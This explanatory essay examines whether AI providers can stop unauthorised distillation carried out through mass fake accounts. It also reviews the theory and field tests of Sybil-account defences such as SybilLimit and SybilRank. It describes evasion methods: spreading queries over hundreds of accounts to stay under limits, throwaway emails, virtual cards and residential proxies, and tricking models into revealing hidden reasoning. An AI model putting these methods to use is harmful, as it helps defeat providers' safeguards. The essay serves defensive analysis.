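# Can AI Providers Stop Capability Extraction Through Mass Fake Accounts?

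## Fake accounts, distillation and what stopping them would mean

Unauthorised distillation copies some of an AI model's abilities without the permission of the company that runs it. A developer sends the model many requests and trains its own model on the answers. The leading providers forbid this and look out for it, so developers who do it on a large scale spread their requests over accounts that pose as unrelated customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three such campaigns against the company's Claude models. Together, the campaigns used about 24,000 accounts and collected more than 16 million exchanges, each consisting of a request and the model's response.

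### How people reach a hosted model

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Providers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their best models' weights private. Customers send in text, images or files and get answers back. Individuals mostly do this through a subscription to a chat application or a coding tool. Businesses and programmers tend to use the application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests automatically. Cloud companies also offer the models to their customers, and aggregators offer many providers' models through a single interface.

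Proxy resellers sell access to a model through accounts they control. They do much of their business in China, where Anthropic does not offer commercial access and where developers call such a service a "transfer station". The reseller's server forwards each customer's request to the model under one of the reseller's accounts and sends back the answer. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* lists account farms, platforms that rent out phone numbers for sign-up checks, and brokers who make false credentials among the suppliers of these services. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off*, which reports an investigation by the researcher Zilan Qian, resellers keep their prices low partly by using stolen credentials and partly by passing off one model as another. They also save their users' prompts and the model's outputs and sell them as training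 data, so a developer can buy exchanges with a model without opening an account.

For each account, the provider sees an email address, a payment method, the IP addresses it uses, the timing and volume of its requests, and usually their text. Some of these details can link accounts to each other. In one of the February cases, Anthropic noticed shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. In a joint advisory on distillation campaigns (2026), three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, advise providers to also look for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage and subscriptions whose use is out of proportion to their price.

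An operator can disguise most of this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that used throwaway email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. The provider also sees less on some routes. Aggregators can obscure who sent a request, and some services run under "zero data retention", which means the provider does not keep the text. The provider does not see what the customer later does with the answers on any route.

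### Distillation, step by step

In distillation, one model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher). The developer chooses prompts that exercise the desired skill, such as programming problems or tasks that require operating other software. The developer then sends the prompts to the teacher and stores each one with its response.

The most valuable part of a response is often the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model produces before its final answer. A trace shows how the teacher model reached its answer, so a student model can learn the method as well as the answer. Providers usually hide traces or show only a summary, and developers who want them try to trick the model into writing them out. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign in which the operators manipulated the model into reproducing its hidden reasoning,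 without breaking any encryption.

The next step is filtering, because raw responses include wrong answers, refusals and duplicates, which a student model would also learn from. OpenAI says in a statement quoted by Computer Weekly that Chinese developers now run multi-stage pipelines that include large-scale data cleaning. The teacher model can also do the cleaning. One of the developers Anthropic described in September sent captured reasoning back through Claude to tidy it up for training.

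The last step is to train the student on what remains. Write x for a prompt and y₁, y₂, … for the teacher's response, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). Training adjusts the student's weights θ to make this quantity small, added up over the whole collection:

−Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p_θ is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the response so far. The sum is large when the student assigns low probability to the teacher's tokens, so reducing it makes the student answer more like the teacher. An outsider normally has only the teacher's text, while a company distilling its own model can do better by also training the student on the teacher's internal probabilities or activations.

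A strong model can be used to train another by scoring its work, as well as by giving it answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Anthropic found the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek using Claude to provide such scores by grading answers against a rubric.

None of these steps yields the teacher's weights. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, said that distillation works only as part of a larger training process and cannot "steal" a model wholesale, though it can let a developer speed up or skip some phases. *DistillGuard* (2026), a study of defences, considers a more alarming case, in which an attacker replicates a model's capabilities with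 a few thousand queries costing tens of dollars. The number of exchanges a developer needs depends on its goal, which helps reconcile the two accounts. A few thousand examples may be enough to teach a small model a narrow skill, while a general competitor to Claude or GPT needs far more, along with a great deal of other training.

### When distillation is unauthorised

Providers routinely distil their largest models into smaller ones, which cost less to run. Toner gives the example of Google's Gemini Flash models, which derive from larger Gemini models. Academics also distil commercial models in their research, and providers mostly tolerate this as long as the result does not compete with them. Some developers publish models under licences that permit distillation.

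A use is unauthorised when the provider has not permitted it. In a June 2026 passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic says that using Claude to develop competing models violates its terms of service. Toner points out that a breach of those terms is a contractual matter. The providers' labels differ slightly in scope. OpenAI defines "adversarial distillation" as the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to train, reproduce or improve another. That would cover a company that did so openly under its real name. Anthropic reserves "illicit distillation" for covert campaigns on an industrial scale, typically relying on fraud. Using stolen payment cards or false identities is a separate wrong, and it leaves evidence that the prompts may not provide.

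Providers often can't identify distillation from the prompts alone. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body for developers of advanced AI, lists common techniques of adversarial distillation, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or for an explanation of how the model graded an answer, and adds that each has harmless uses. For example, a teacher preparing a mathematics lesson may also ask for worked steps. *DistillGuard* goes further and says that a distillation query is indistinguishable from a legitimate one at the API. That is true of a single query, but not of a large collection of queries if someone can tell which ones belong together.

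### Sybil accounts

Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one party uses many false identities. *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur's 2002 paper on peer-to-peer networks, distinguishes an entity, the actual party at the other end of a connection, from an identity, which is all the rest of the system can detect. Peer-to-peer systems often store copies of a file on several machines in case one of them is faulty or hostile. If those machines are really one machine using several identities, the extra copies give no protection.

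A model provider has a different problem, since it does not rely on its customers to check one another's work. But it gives each account a usage allowance and judges behaviour largely account by account. Both practices assume that an account is roughly one customer.

If a hypothetical provider lets each account send 1,000 requests a day, a developer who wants 600,000 exchanges would need 600 days with one account, running at the limit every day. With 200 accounts sending 100 requests a day each, the job would take 30 days, and every account would stay at a tenth of the limit. Halving the limit would not affect these accounts. If the provider lowered it to 50, the developer would need another 200 accounts to keep that pace, but the new limit would also cut off every honest customer who sends more than 50 requests a day. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes the same asymmetry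 between a single account, which needs a conspicuously high query rate, and an adversary with hundreds of accounts, who can make each one behave like a benign user.

The provider has to look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. One such request looks innocent, but it becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

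Resellers complicate this because several people can also share one account. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* mentions friends who share a password to avoid paying twice. A proxy reseller controls many accounts, and each may carry requests from many unconnected people. One network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at a time and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests. A provider that links all those accounts to one operator has found the reseller, but it still has to work out which of the reseller's customers is training a model.

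### Three meanings of "stop"

"Stopping" a campaign might mean preventing the fake accounts. Providers try to do this by checking identity, phone numbers and payment, and by banning accounts that slip through. These measures succeed only if the organisation can't get and keep the access it needs, and a provider can ban many accounts without achieving that. When Anthropic banned the pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, which it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

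A more modest aim is to catch the campaign before it has collected enough useful exchanges. The provider can meet this standard even if fake accounts open freely, as long as it links them and shuts them down in time. Anthropic detected a campaign by the Chinese developer MiniMax while it was still running and before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but Anthropic also counted over 13 million exchanges. Whether that was early enough depends on how many more MiniMax needed, which an outsider can hardly know.

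The provider can also try to make the collected data less useful, for example by summarising the reasoning trace. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering responses when a provider suspects distillation. These defences succeed if a student model trained on the data learns little, even if the fake accounts stay active and keep collecting responses.

Any of these can work while the others fail. Suppose the invented provider bans 20 of the developer's 200 accounts every day, and each replacement takes a day. The remaining 180 accounts collect 18,000 exchanges a day instead of 20,000, so the campaign lasts about 33 days rather than 30. If each account raises its rate from 100 requests a day to about 111, the delay disappears. The provider would have banned hundreds of accounts and achieved almost nothing, unless the answers were of little use for training. Perfect control of new accounts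 could also fail to stop extraction, because a developer might buy transcripts from a reseller whose older accounts still worked.

The Chinese developer Zhipu tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Anthropic's Fable model and, by Anthropic's account, gave up because the model's safeguards degraded the attempt. It then switched to an older Claude model and to another company's leading model, whose safeguards Zhipu's staff thought were weaker. Anthropic had protected Fable's data but had not kept Zhipu off its service, and part of the problem moved to a competitor.

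Providers have started to measure the protection of individual requests and responses apart from the disruption of coordinated campaigns. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, for example, reports progress on each separately. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report on that announcement, describes the goal as leaving distillers with less data, at a higher cost and a slower pace, rather than stopping them completely. It also reports that OpenAI bans thousands and sometimes tens of thousands of coordinated accounts a week. That number could reflect good detection, a plentiful supply of new accounts, or both.

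The amount of data harvested is a more informative measure. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods cut that amount by around 90 to 99%. In the invented example, such a cut would leave the developer with 6,000 to 60,000 of the 600,000 exchanges. That is probably too few to build a general competitor, but even 6,000 is in the range that *DistillGuard* considers dangerous.

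### Kinds of evidence

Providers have the best view of real campaigns because only they hold the logs, but they choose what to publish and have a commercial interest in the subject. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence when it blamed people associated with the Chinese company Moonshot AI for parts of one campaign. Mathematical proofs about false identities can rule out certain guarantees, but only under their stated assumptions. Studies of social platforms cover many fake accounts found in actual use, but most of those accounts exist to reach other users, not to collect answers. Market prices show roughly what an attacker pays for an account, but not what the resulting data is worth. Outside researchers studying detection on AI services have had to simulate the traffic because, according to Lee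 (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, no public labelled dataset of adversarial use exists. Lee's detector did very well against the simulation's true labels but poorly against the incomplete labels that a provider's staff would have. Laboratory distillation can show directly how much a student model learns from protected data, but researchers have to make assumptions about the attacker because the training methods behind real campaigns are unknown, as *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, found that the same defence could count as effective or not depending on how many queries the attacker could make, how much other data they had, and how they used the interface.

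## What theory proves about fake identities

The earliest proofs about fake identities come from Douceur. They show that, without outside help, computers on an open network can tell that two identities belong to different parties only under conditions that no large system meets. Later researchers got stronger guarantees by adding an assumption about whom people trust.

### Douceur's result

In Douceur's model, correct entities (the parties behind the identities) follow the rules and present one identity each, while faulty ones may do anything their resources allow. All entities communicate by broadcasting messages that reach everyone within a fixed time. An entity can use a private key to prove that it sent an earlier message, but it can also generate a second key and write as someone else. The model has no direct cables between entities, because a cable would show that a distinct machine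 is at the other end. The model otherwise favours the defender, since attackers cannot block messages or flood the network, so a defence that fails in it is unlikely to work on a real network.

Without an authority to vouch for newcomers, an entity has to test them itself or rely on other entities' tests. A useful test is a task that one party could not complete while posing as two. For example, the tester can give each identity a computational puzzle with a time limit, or ask each one to store a large amount of random data.

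The time limit has to be long enough for the weakest honest machine to pass. If that machine can barely solve one puzzle in time, an attacker with ρ times its computing power can solve ρ puzzles (rounded down) and present that many identities. For example, if the weakest machine is an old laptop, an attacker with a hundred times its power gets a hundred identities.

The tester also has to test everyone at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker can solve one puzzle, get an identity accepted, and use the same computer for the next, with no limit on the number of identities. Storage is a partial exception because the tester can keep asking for random excerpts of the data, which prevents the attacker from freeing the disk for another identity. But the test only works if the data fills most of a participant's disk, which leaves honest participants little room for anything else.

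Letting entities vouch for newcomers they have tested creates further openings for attackers. If a newcomer needs q vouchers, an attacker who gets q identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with no more resources than the weakest honest machine can gain multiple identities if honest entities run their tests at different times. For example, if there are 1,000 honest entities and a newcomer needs 10 vouchers, the attacker can divide the entities into 100 groups of 10, pass each group's tests under a different name, and end up with 100 identities.

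Douceur concludes that such tests are reliable only if all parties have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all identities at the same time, and more vouchers are required than there are faulty parties in the system. He argues that in a large system these conditions are neither reasonable to assume nor possible to enforce.

### An AI provider as the authority

The proof allows one exception, a trusted authority that certifies identities. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, this is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely, but the authority must ensure that each entity gets exactly one identity, and Douceur offers no method for that.

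An AI provider looks like such an authority, since nobody gets an account unless the provider issues it, so the impossibility result does not apply to it directly. But the provider can't see who is behind an account and has to infer this from things other organisations issue, such as a phone number, a bank card or a passport. Douceur warned about relying on other bodies in this way. Some peer-to-peer systems of the time identified machines partly by their IP addresses, which helps only while somebody controls how many addresses each party can get. A proposed privacy feature of the IPv6 address format would have removed much of that control, though its designers were working on an unrelated problem.

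A phone check at sign-up has the same weakness as puzzles set one after another, because the operator can rent a number, receive the confirmation code for one account, and then return the number to the rental platform. A monthly subscription is closer to the repeated storage test, because the operator has to keep paying for every account at once.

Identity documents are better evidence. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check that requires a physical, government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* lists a mismatch between the ID photo and the selfie among the reasons for refusal. But these checks do not strictly limit each person to one account. When OpenAI introduced its check, each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days (Biometric Update, *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*, 2025), so one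 person could verify about four a year.

Even a perfect document check would tie an account to a person, while the party behind a distillation campaign is usually an organisation. A developer with 200 willing employees or paid recruits can present 200 genuine passports. If the authority counts people, its count of 200 is correct, yet one developer chooses the queries for all 200 accounts. The provider can make fake accounts harder to get, but Douceur's exception requires knowing which accounts belong to the same party.

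### Counting links instead of accounts

Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2006), in *SybilGuard*, accepted that an authority checking driving licences would make Sybil attacks much harder. But they worried that requiring documents or payment would scare users away, and that no single authority would have everyone's trust. They chose instead to rely on trust between people, which an attacker can't multiply as easily as accounts.

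Their method uses a network in which each account is a node and a link joins two accounts whose owners know and trust each other. A link between a real user and a Sybil account is called an attack edge. The two owners confirm their link outside the system, for instance by agreeing on a secret key over the phone. If an attacker fools a real user, the two share one key and therefore one link, and opening another thousand accounts does not give the attacker a second link to that user.

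An attacker who opens many accounts thus creates a bottleneck. Removing 10 attack edges might cut 10,000 Sybil accounts off from everyone else, but if real users are densely connected, removing 10 links will never cut off 10,000 of them. The bottleneck alone does not show which side is real, because the attacker can connect the Sybil accounts in any pattern, including a copy of the real network. The methods therefore start from a user known to be real.

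A random walk can use the bottleneck without anyone having to search for it. The walk starts at a real user's account and repeatedly follows a randomly chosen link to a neighbour. In a well-connected network, its position soon depends very little on where it started. The number of steps this takes is the network's mixing time. A network is fast mixing if its mixing time grows only in proportion to log n, where n is the number of accounts. In such a network, a short walk can end almost anywhere among the real users while having few chances to cross an attack edge.

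Let n be the number of real users, g the number of attack edges and w the number of steps in a walk. Yu and colleagues proved that a walk from a randomly chosen real user crosses an attack edge with probability at most gw/n. With a million real users, 1,000 attack edges and 20 steps, that probability is at most 2%. With 2,000 steps the bound is 200%, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 100%.

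### From SybilGuard to SybilRank

In SybilGuard, a real user (the verifier) accepts another account if their long random routes intersect. Each account decides in advance which outgoing link will follow each incoming link, so two routes that enter a real account over the same link stay together from then on. All routes that come in over one attack edge therefore follow the same path and differ only in how many steps they have already taken, which limits them to w. Each route can register one account, so the verifier accepts at most w Sybil accounts per attack edge, or gw in total.

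The routes have to be long enough that two real users' routes are likely to meet. As in the birthday paradox, two people who each pick about √n accounts at random out of n have a good chance of picking one in common. A route needs about log n steps to reach each new random account, so its length, w, has to be about √n log n. In a simulated network of a million users, w was 1,906. SybilGuard accepts O(√n log n) Sybil accounts per attack edge, which means at most some constant times √n log n for large n. The guarantee holds only if the number of attack edges, g, grows more slowly than √n/log n.

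*SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) replaces the long route with many short ones. Let m be the number of links among real users. Each account takes r routes, where r is a constant times √m, and each route has only about log n steps. The verifier accepts an account if the last link of any of its routes matches the last link of any of the verifier's own. *SoK* (Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, 2013), a survey of these defences, explains why real users usually pass. If two users each pick √m links at random out of m, the probability that they have at least one in common is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. If each picks three times as many, it rises above 99.9%.

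Sybil accounts match far less often. In each of the r rounds, the attacker can register accounts at no more than w last links per attack edge on the real side, which makes gwr in total. Each of the verifier's r last links is one of 2m possibilities, since a route can follow a link in either direction. The expected number of matches is therefore about

r × gwr / 2m = gw × r²/2m

Because r² is a constant times m, the last factor is a constant, so the product is a constant times gw. Since w is now only about log n, this gives O(log n) Sybil accounts per attack edge.

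Some of the verifier's own routes will cross attack edges, and the attacker could fake any number of matches on those routes. SybilLimit therefore caps how many accounts each last link can admit, which keeps these admissions to O(log n) per attack edge as well. The guarantee holds as long as g grows more slowly than n/log n, so SybilLimit tolerates many more attack edges than SybilGuard. This approach can be improved only slightly, because an attacker who adds just a few accounts per attack edge leaves the mixing time normal. Yu and colleagues proved that every method based on mixing time must admit at least a constant number of fake accounts per attack edge.

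SybilGuard and SybilLimit let users judge each other without anyone seeing the whole network. *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) presents SybilRank, a method for social platforms, which can see the whole network. The platform picks some accounts that its staff have checked and divides a fixed amount of "trust" among them. At each step, every account splits its trust equally among its neighbours. An account's share of the trust is the probability that a random walk from one of the starting accounts would be at that account after the same number of steps. The platform stops after about log n steps, divides each account's trust by its number of links, and ranks the accounts by the result. Human reviewers can then start with the lowest-ranked accounts.

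The paper gives an example with five real accounts and four Sybil accounts, where one attack edge connects the two groups. Two of the real accounts start with 324 units of trust each. After four steps, the Sybil accounts together hold 98 of the 648 units. None of them has more than 18 units per link, while every real account has at least 30. If the process continues until the amounts settle, every account has 27 units per link and the ranking is useless, so the process must stop early.

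Cao and colleagues proved that if the network is fast mixing and the attacker places g attack edges at random, O(g log n) Sybil accounts rank above real users. This is again O(log n) per attack edge, though n here counts all accounts on the platform, including Sybils.

### A network of a million users

The O(…) notation hides constants, so actual numbers have to come from simulation. In a simulated network with a million real users, Yu and colleagues found that SybilGuard accepted about 2,000 Sybil accounts per attack edge and SybilLimit about 10. Multiplying these figures by the number of attack edges gives the following totals:

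| Attack edges | Sybil accounts under SybilGuard | Sybil accounts under SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40,000 | 200 |
| 500 | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| 2,000 | 4,000,000 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 20,000,000 | 100,000 |
| 20,000 | no limit | 200,000 |
| 100,000 | no limit | 1,000,000 |

The totals grow in proportion to the number of attack edges until the guarantee fails, at about 15,000 edges for SybilGuard and about 100,000 for SybilLimit. SybilRank's theorem implies the same proportional growth but does not give the constant needed to add a column for it.

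These methods were designed for systems in which accounts vote or keep copies of each other's files, where an attacker needs a large share of all accounts to do damage. Yu explained in *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks* (2011) that a typical voting protocol can tolerate half as many Sybil accounts as real ones, or 500,000 in this example. SybilLimit accepts fewer than that with up to about 50,000 attack edges.

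Copying a model takes far fewer accounts than swaying a vote among a million users, so a bound that protects the vote could still leave plenty of room for a distillation campaign. Under SybilLimit, the reseller network that Anthropic found, with more than 20,000 accounts at a time, would need only about 2,000 attack edges. The hypothetical developer with 200 accounts would need about 20.

Wrongly rejecting real users also matters more to an AI provider than to a shared backup system. In the experiments that Yu summarises, SybilLimit accepted about 95% of real users. When a backup system rejects the rest, it mainly loses the unused space on their disks. If an AI provider with a million real users approved accounts with the same test, it would turn away about 50,000 legitimate customers.

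### What the proofs assume

SybilLimit's guarantee uses two small numbers, ε and δ, which its designers can choose. Suppose the real users' part of the network is fast mixing and the number of attack edges, g, grows more slowly than n/log n, where n is the number of real users. Then at least (1 − ε)n real users each have a probability of at least 1 − δ of accepting both O(log n) Sybil accounts per attack edge and at least (1 − ε)n real users. The guarantee does not cover the remaining real users.

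Fast mixing requires that real users not form communities with only a few links between them. If they do, a walk that starts in one community rarely reaches the others, and a distant group of real users looks much like a group of Sybil accounts. The guarantee weakens gradually as mixing gets slower. Yu shows that for a mixing time of t steps, SybilLimit accepts O(t) Sybil accounts per attack edge, as long as g grows more slowly than n/t. A network that needs 200 steps instead of 20 would therefore have a bound about ten times as high. Designers could keep the walks short instead, but the method would then reject more real users.

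The proofs also assume that attack edges are scarce. They limit how many accounts an attacker can get through each attack edge, but the number of edges depends on how readily real users trust strangers. Cao and Yang (2013) point out in *SybilFence* that an attacker can evade these defences by soliciting many links to real users. Alvisi and colleagues proved that with enough attack edges, an attacker can attach a Sybil network as large as the real one and leave almost no bottleneck to detect. They also doubt that real social networks are fast mixing or have few attack edges.

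The guarantees also depend on where the attack edges are. Those of SybilGuard and SybilLimit hold even if the attacker chooses the locations, but they don't cover every user close to an attack edge. If nine of someone's ten contacts are Sybil accounts, most walks from that person go directly to Sybil accounts. SybilRank's theorem assumes the edges are placed at random, so it doesn't cover an attacker who befriends people near the starting accounts. Yu warns that such targeting would succeed if a system picked a few trusted users and applied their verdicts to everyone. An AI provider makes one decision about each account for its whole service, so it would face this risk if it relied on a few starting accounts.

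Finally, all these methods need a network of trust between users, and customers of an AI provider have no reason to declare whom they trust. The provider can instead build an account-linking graph, which joins accounts that share traits such as a payment card, network address or device. However well connected that graph is, the bounds on Sybil accounts per attack edge do not apply to it, because its links have a different meaning. SybilLimit rejects accounts that have no links to real users, so an attacker wants as many of those links as possible. In an account-linking graph, a link suggests that two accounts have the same owner, so an attacker tries to avoid links, and an account with none looks innocent.

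## Tests of graph methods on real social networks

Social platforms have the friendship networks that these methods need, and from 2010 onwards researchers used those networks to check the proofs' assumptions. Real networks mixed more slowly, and fake accounts befriended far more real users, than the designers had assumed. SybilRank still helped one platform's staff find fake accounts many times faster than before.

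### Slow mixing and separate communities

*Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs* (Mohaisen, Yun and Kim, 2010) studied 15 datasets of about 4,000 to 1.1 million people. It compared a random walk's probability of being at each account after a given number of steps with the value that probability eventually approaches. The gap between the two sets of probabilities, called the total variation distance, runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

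For the large networks, they calculated a minimum mixing time from μ, the second-largest eigenvalue (in absolute value) of the matrix of step probabilities. It lies between 0 and 1, and a value close to 1 means slow mixing. From the worst-placed account, the number of steps a walk needs to bring the distance below ε is at least

μ / (2(1 − μ)) × ln(1/(2ε))

In DBLP, a co-authorship network of computer scientists, μ is about 0.9975, so a random walk needs at least about 320 steps to get within 0.1 of its stationary distribution.

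Mohaisen and colleagues estimated that, to come within a distance of 0.1 of its stationary distribution, a random walk needs at least roughly 100 to 400 steps on DBLP, YouTube and Facebook, and 1,500 to 2,500 on the blogging site LiveJournal. SybilLimit's experiments used walks of 10 or 15 steps. Walks of 300 steps would admit about 20 times as many Sybil accounts per attack edge as walks of 15. The 0.1 target is also lenient, since the proofs use a distance of about 1/n for a network of n users, or one millionth for a million users.

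These minimums apply to the worst starting point. Most walks need fewer steps, though most still need more than 15. A system that kept its walks short would mainly reject people in remote parts of the network. SybilLimit's designers had also removed people with few links before their tests. When Mohaisen and colleagues did the same to DBLP, the network mixed much faster but shrank from 614,981 people to 145,497. A real service that did this would turn away about three quarters of its users.

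The co-authorship networks, whose members usually know each other, mixed slowly, while Facebook, where people link more casually, mixed faster. The proofs assume that links reflect real trust and that the network mixes fast, and these data suggest that it is hard to have both.

Communities explain much of the slow mixing, and they also limit what the methods can detect. *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) compared SybilGuard and SybilLimit with two other methods, SybilInfer and SumUp. It found that all four in effect rank accounts by how well connected they are to a trusted account, and that the methods' settings only determine the cutoff. In an artificial network with two communities of 256 accounts each, the four rankings had little in common except that each put most of the trusted account's own community in the first 256 places.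 An ordinary algorithm for finding communities detected Sybil accounts about as well as the specialised methods.

To measure how much communities reduce accuracy, Viswanath and colleagues started with a network of 512 real accounts and gradually rearranged its links to form two separate communities, without changing how many friends anyone had. They then attached 256 Sybil accounts through 40 attack edges. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen real account ranks above a randomly chosen Sybil account. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. As the communities became more distinct, the AUC of all four methods fell to nearly 0.5.

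In eight real networks with simulated Sybil accounts attached, detection also tended to be less accurate where communities were stronger. The correlation between community strength and AUC was −0.81. Eight networks are a small sample, but the result agrees with the controlled experiment.

Viswanath and colleagues also let the attacker choose where to place the attack edges. In a Facebook network of 514 graduate students, placing these edges closer to the trusted user pushed the AUC well below 0.5, meaning the methods tended to rank Sybil accounts above real ones. The attacker needed no extra links but had to know who the trusted user was.

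### How many friends fake accounts make

Simulated Sybil accounts have only as many real friends as the researcher gives them. Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011), in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, used records from Renren, then China's largest social network, with 120 million users. They studied about 660,000 Sybil accounts that Renren had banned, including about 100,000 that their own detector had found.

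Most of these accounts had no link to another Sybil account. The paper gives the share as over 70% in one place and 80% in another. The rest formed 7,094 clusters, nearly all tiny. The largest had 63,541 accounts, with 134,941 links among themselves and more than 9.8 million links to real users (attack edges), or about 155 attack edges per account. Every cluster had more attack edges than internal links.

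The few links between Sybil accounts seem to have been accidents. An operator who wanted to make new accounts look established would probably link them to each other first and approach real users later. But in a sample of 1,000 accounts from the largest cluster, links to other Sybil accounts appeared at random times. Yang and colleagues found that three popular tools for running such accounts advertised a search for popular users to befriend. A successful Sybil account is popular and accepts almost every friend request, so the tools sometimes chose one by mistake.

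Yang and colleagues concluded that the existing graph defences were unlikely to work on such networks, though they did not run the methods on Renren's data. Cao and colleagues replied that the defences do not need Sybil accounts to form close-knit groups, only that there be few attack edges. But Renren did not meet that condition either. SybilLimit's limit of about 10 Sybil accounts per attack edge does not constrain an attacker who has 155 attack edges for every account.

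In a labelled sample of 1,000 Sybil and 1,000 ordinary accounts on Renren, users accepted on average 26% of the Sybil accounts' friend requests, compared with 79% of those from ordinary accounts. The Sybil accounts' operators made up for the low acceptance rate by sending many more requests and by approaching popular users, who were more open to strangers.

In *The Socialbot Network*, Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues (2011) tested people's caution directly by running 102 fake Facebook accounts for eight weeks. Software posted quotations as status updates and sent friend requests. Each bot sent only 25 requests a day to avoid CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out automated programs.

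The bots first sent friend requests to 5,053 randomly chosen users, and 976 (19.3%) accepted. The acceptance rate was 22.3% for bots with female profiles and 15.9% for those with male profiles. The bots then sent requests to 3,517 friends of their new friends, and 1,921 (54.6%) accepted. The rate rose with the number of mutual friends, reaching about 80% among users who shared the most friends with the bot.

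In this experiment, each new friendship made the next one easier to get, whereas the proofs assume that the number of attack edges is fixed. The bots gained about 30 real friends each, far fewer than Renren's Sybil accounts, but the experiment was short and the researchers often paused it. Facebook blocked only 20 of the 102 accounts, after users reported them as spam. All 20 had female profiles. An earlier trial used 15 bots that posted no status updates and had no links to one another to make them look established, and Facebook blocked 14 of them.

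### Ranking accounts for human review

Given these findings, a platform cannot safely ban every account a graph method rejects. SybilRank's designers meant it to help human reviewers choose which accounts to inspect, not to decide bans. At Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain, 14 employees reviewed accounts that other users had reported, and only about 5% of the accounts they inspected were fake. SybilRank gave them a list with a higher share of fakes.

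Cao and colleagues ran it on a snapshot of Tuenti from August 2011, with 11 million accounts and 1.4 billion links. They first removed links from accounts with an extremely large number of friends and set aside very recent users, who have few friends even if they are real. An algorithm divided the network into 595 communities. The researchers checked four accounts in each and used those that passed as starting points, so that real users in every community would have a source of trust nearby. This reduces the problem that Viswanath and colleagues found.

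Reviewers inspected the 2,000 lowest-ranked accounts and found that all of them were fake. They then checked 100 randomly chosen accounts from each group of 50,000, working up from the bottom:

| Part of the ranking | Share of fake accounts |
|---|---|
| Lowest 50,000 | 100% of the sample |
| Lowest 200,000 | About 90% |
| Next groups above these | About 50%, then about 10% |

Cao and colleagues estimated that one person could review the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts in about 570 hours and find 180,000 fakes. Finding as many through user reports would take about 10,300 hours.

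A strict guarantee has to limit the total number of fake accounts that get through, including the best-connected ones, while a list for reviewers only has to contain plenty of fakes near the bottom. Suppose a platform has 400,000 fake accounts and half of them each have hundreds of real friends. Those 200,000 create so many attack edges that the guarantee becomes worthless, and many of them will rank among real users. The other 200,000 may still have few friends and collect at the bottom of the list.

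Ranking also tolerates slow mixing, because trust only has to spread more easily among real users than from them to fake accounts. In Tuenti's 25 largest communities, walks from random users mostly needed fewer than 100 steps to settle, while walks from fake accounts took much longer. This comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because it included only fake accounts that SybilRank had caught.

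Human review also makes mistakes less harmful. A reviewer at Tuenti could check 250 to 350 reports an hour, so a real user at the bottom of the list takes only a few seconds to check. If the platform banned accounts automatically, that user would lose their account. On a large platform, even a low error rate can affect many people. Renren's detector combined the rate of friend requests, the share that people accepted and how many of an account's friends knew each other. In tests on the labelled sample, a simple version with fixed thresholds caught 98.7% of Sybil accounts and wrongly flagged 0.5% of ordinary ones. On a platform with 120 million users, 0.5% is about 600,000 people, nearly as many as all the Sybil accounts in the study. Renren adjusted the thresholds continually in the deployed version.

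Tuenti may have been an easier case than Renren. New members needed an invitation, so every fake account started with at least one link, and fake accounts often linked to each other. Of the 50,000 lowest-ranked accounts, 80% had 10 friends or fewer. Fake accounts with many real friends could rank much higher, and Tuenti did not disclose its estimate of how many SybilRank had missed. The results therefore show that SybilRank made good use of reviewers' time, but not what share of all fake accounts they removed. The same would be true of results from an AI provider that used an account-linking graph to choose accounts for review.

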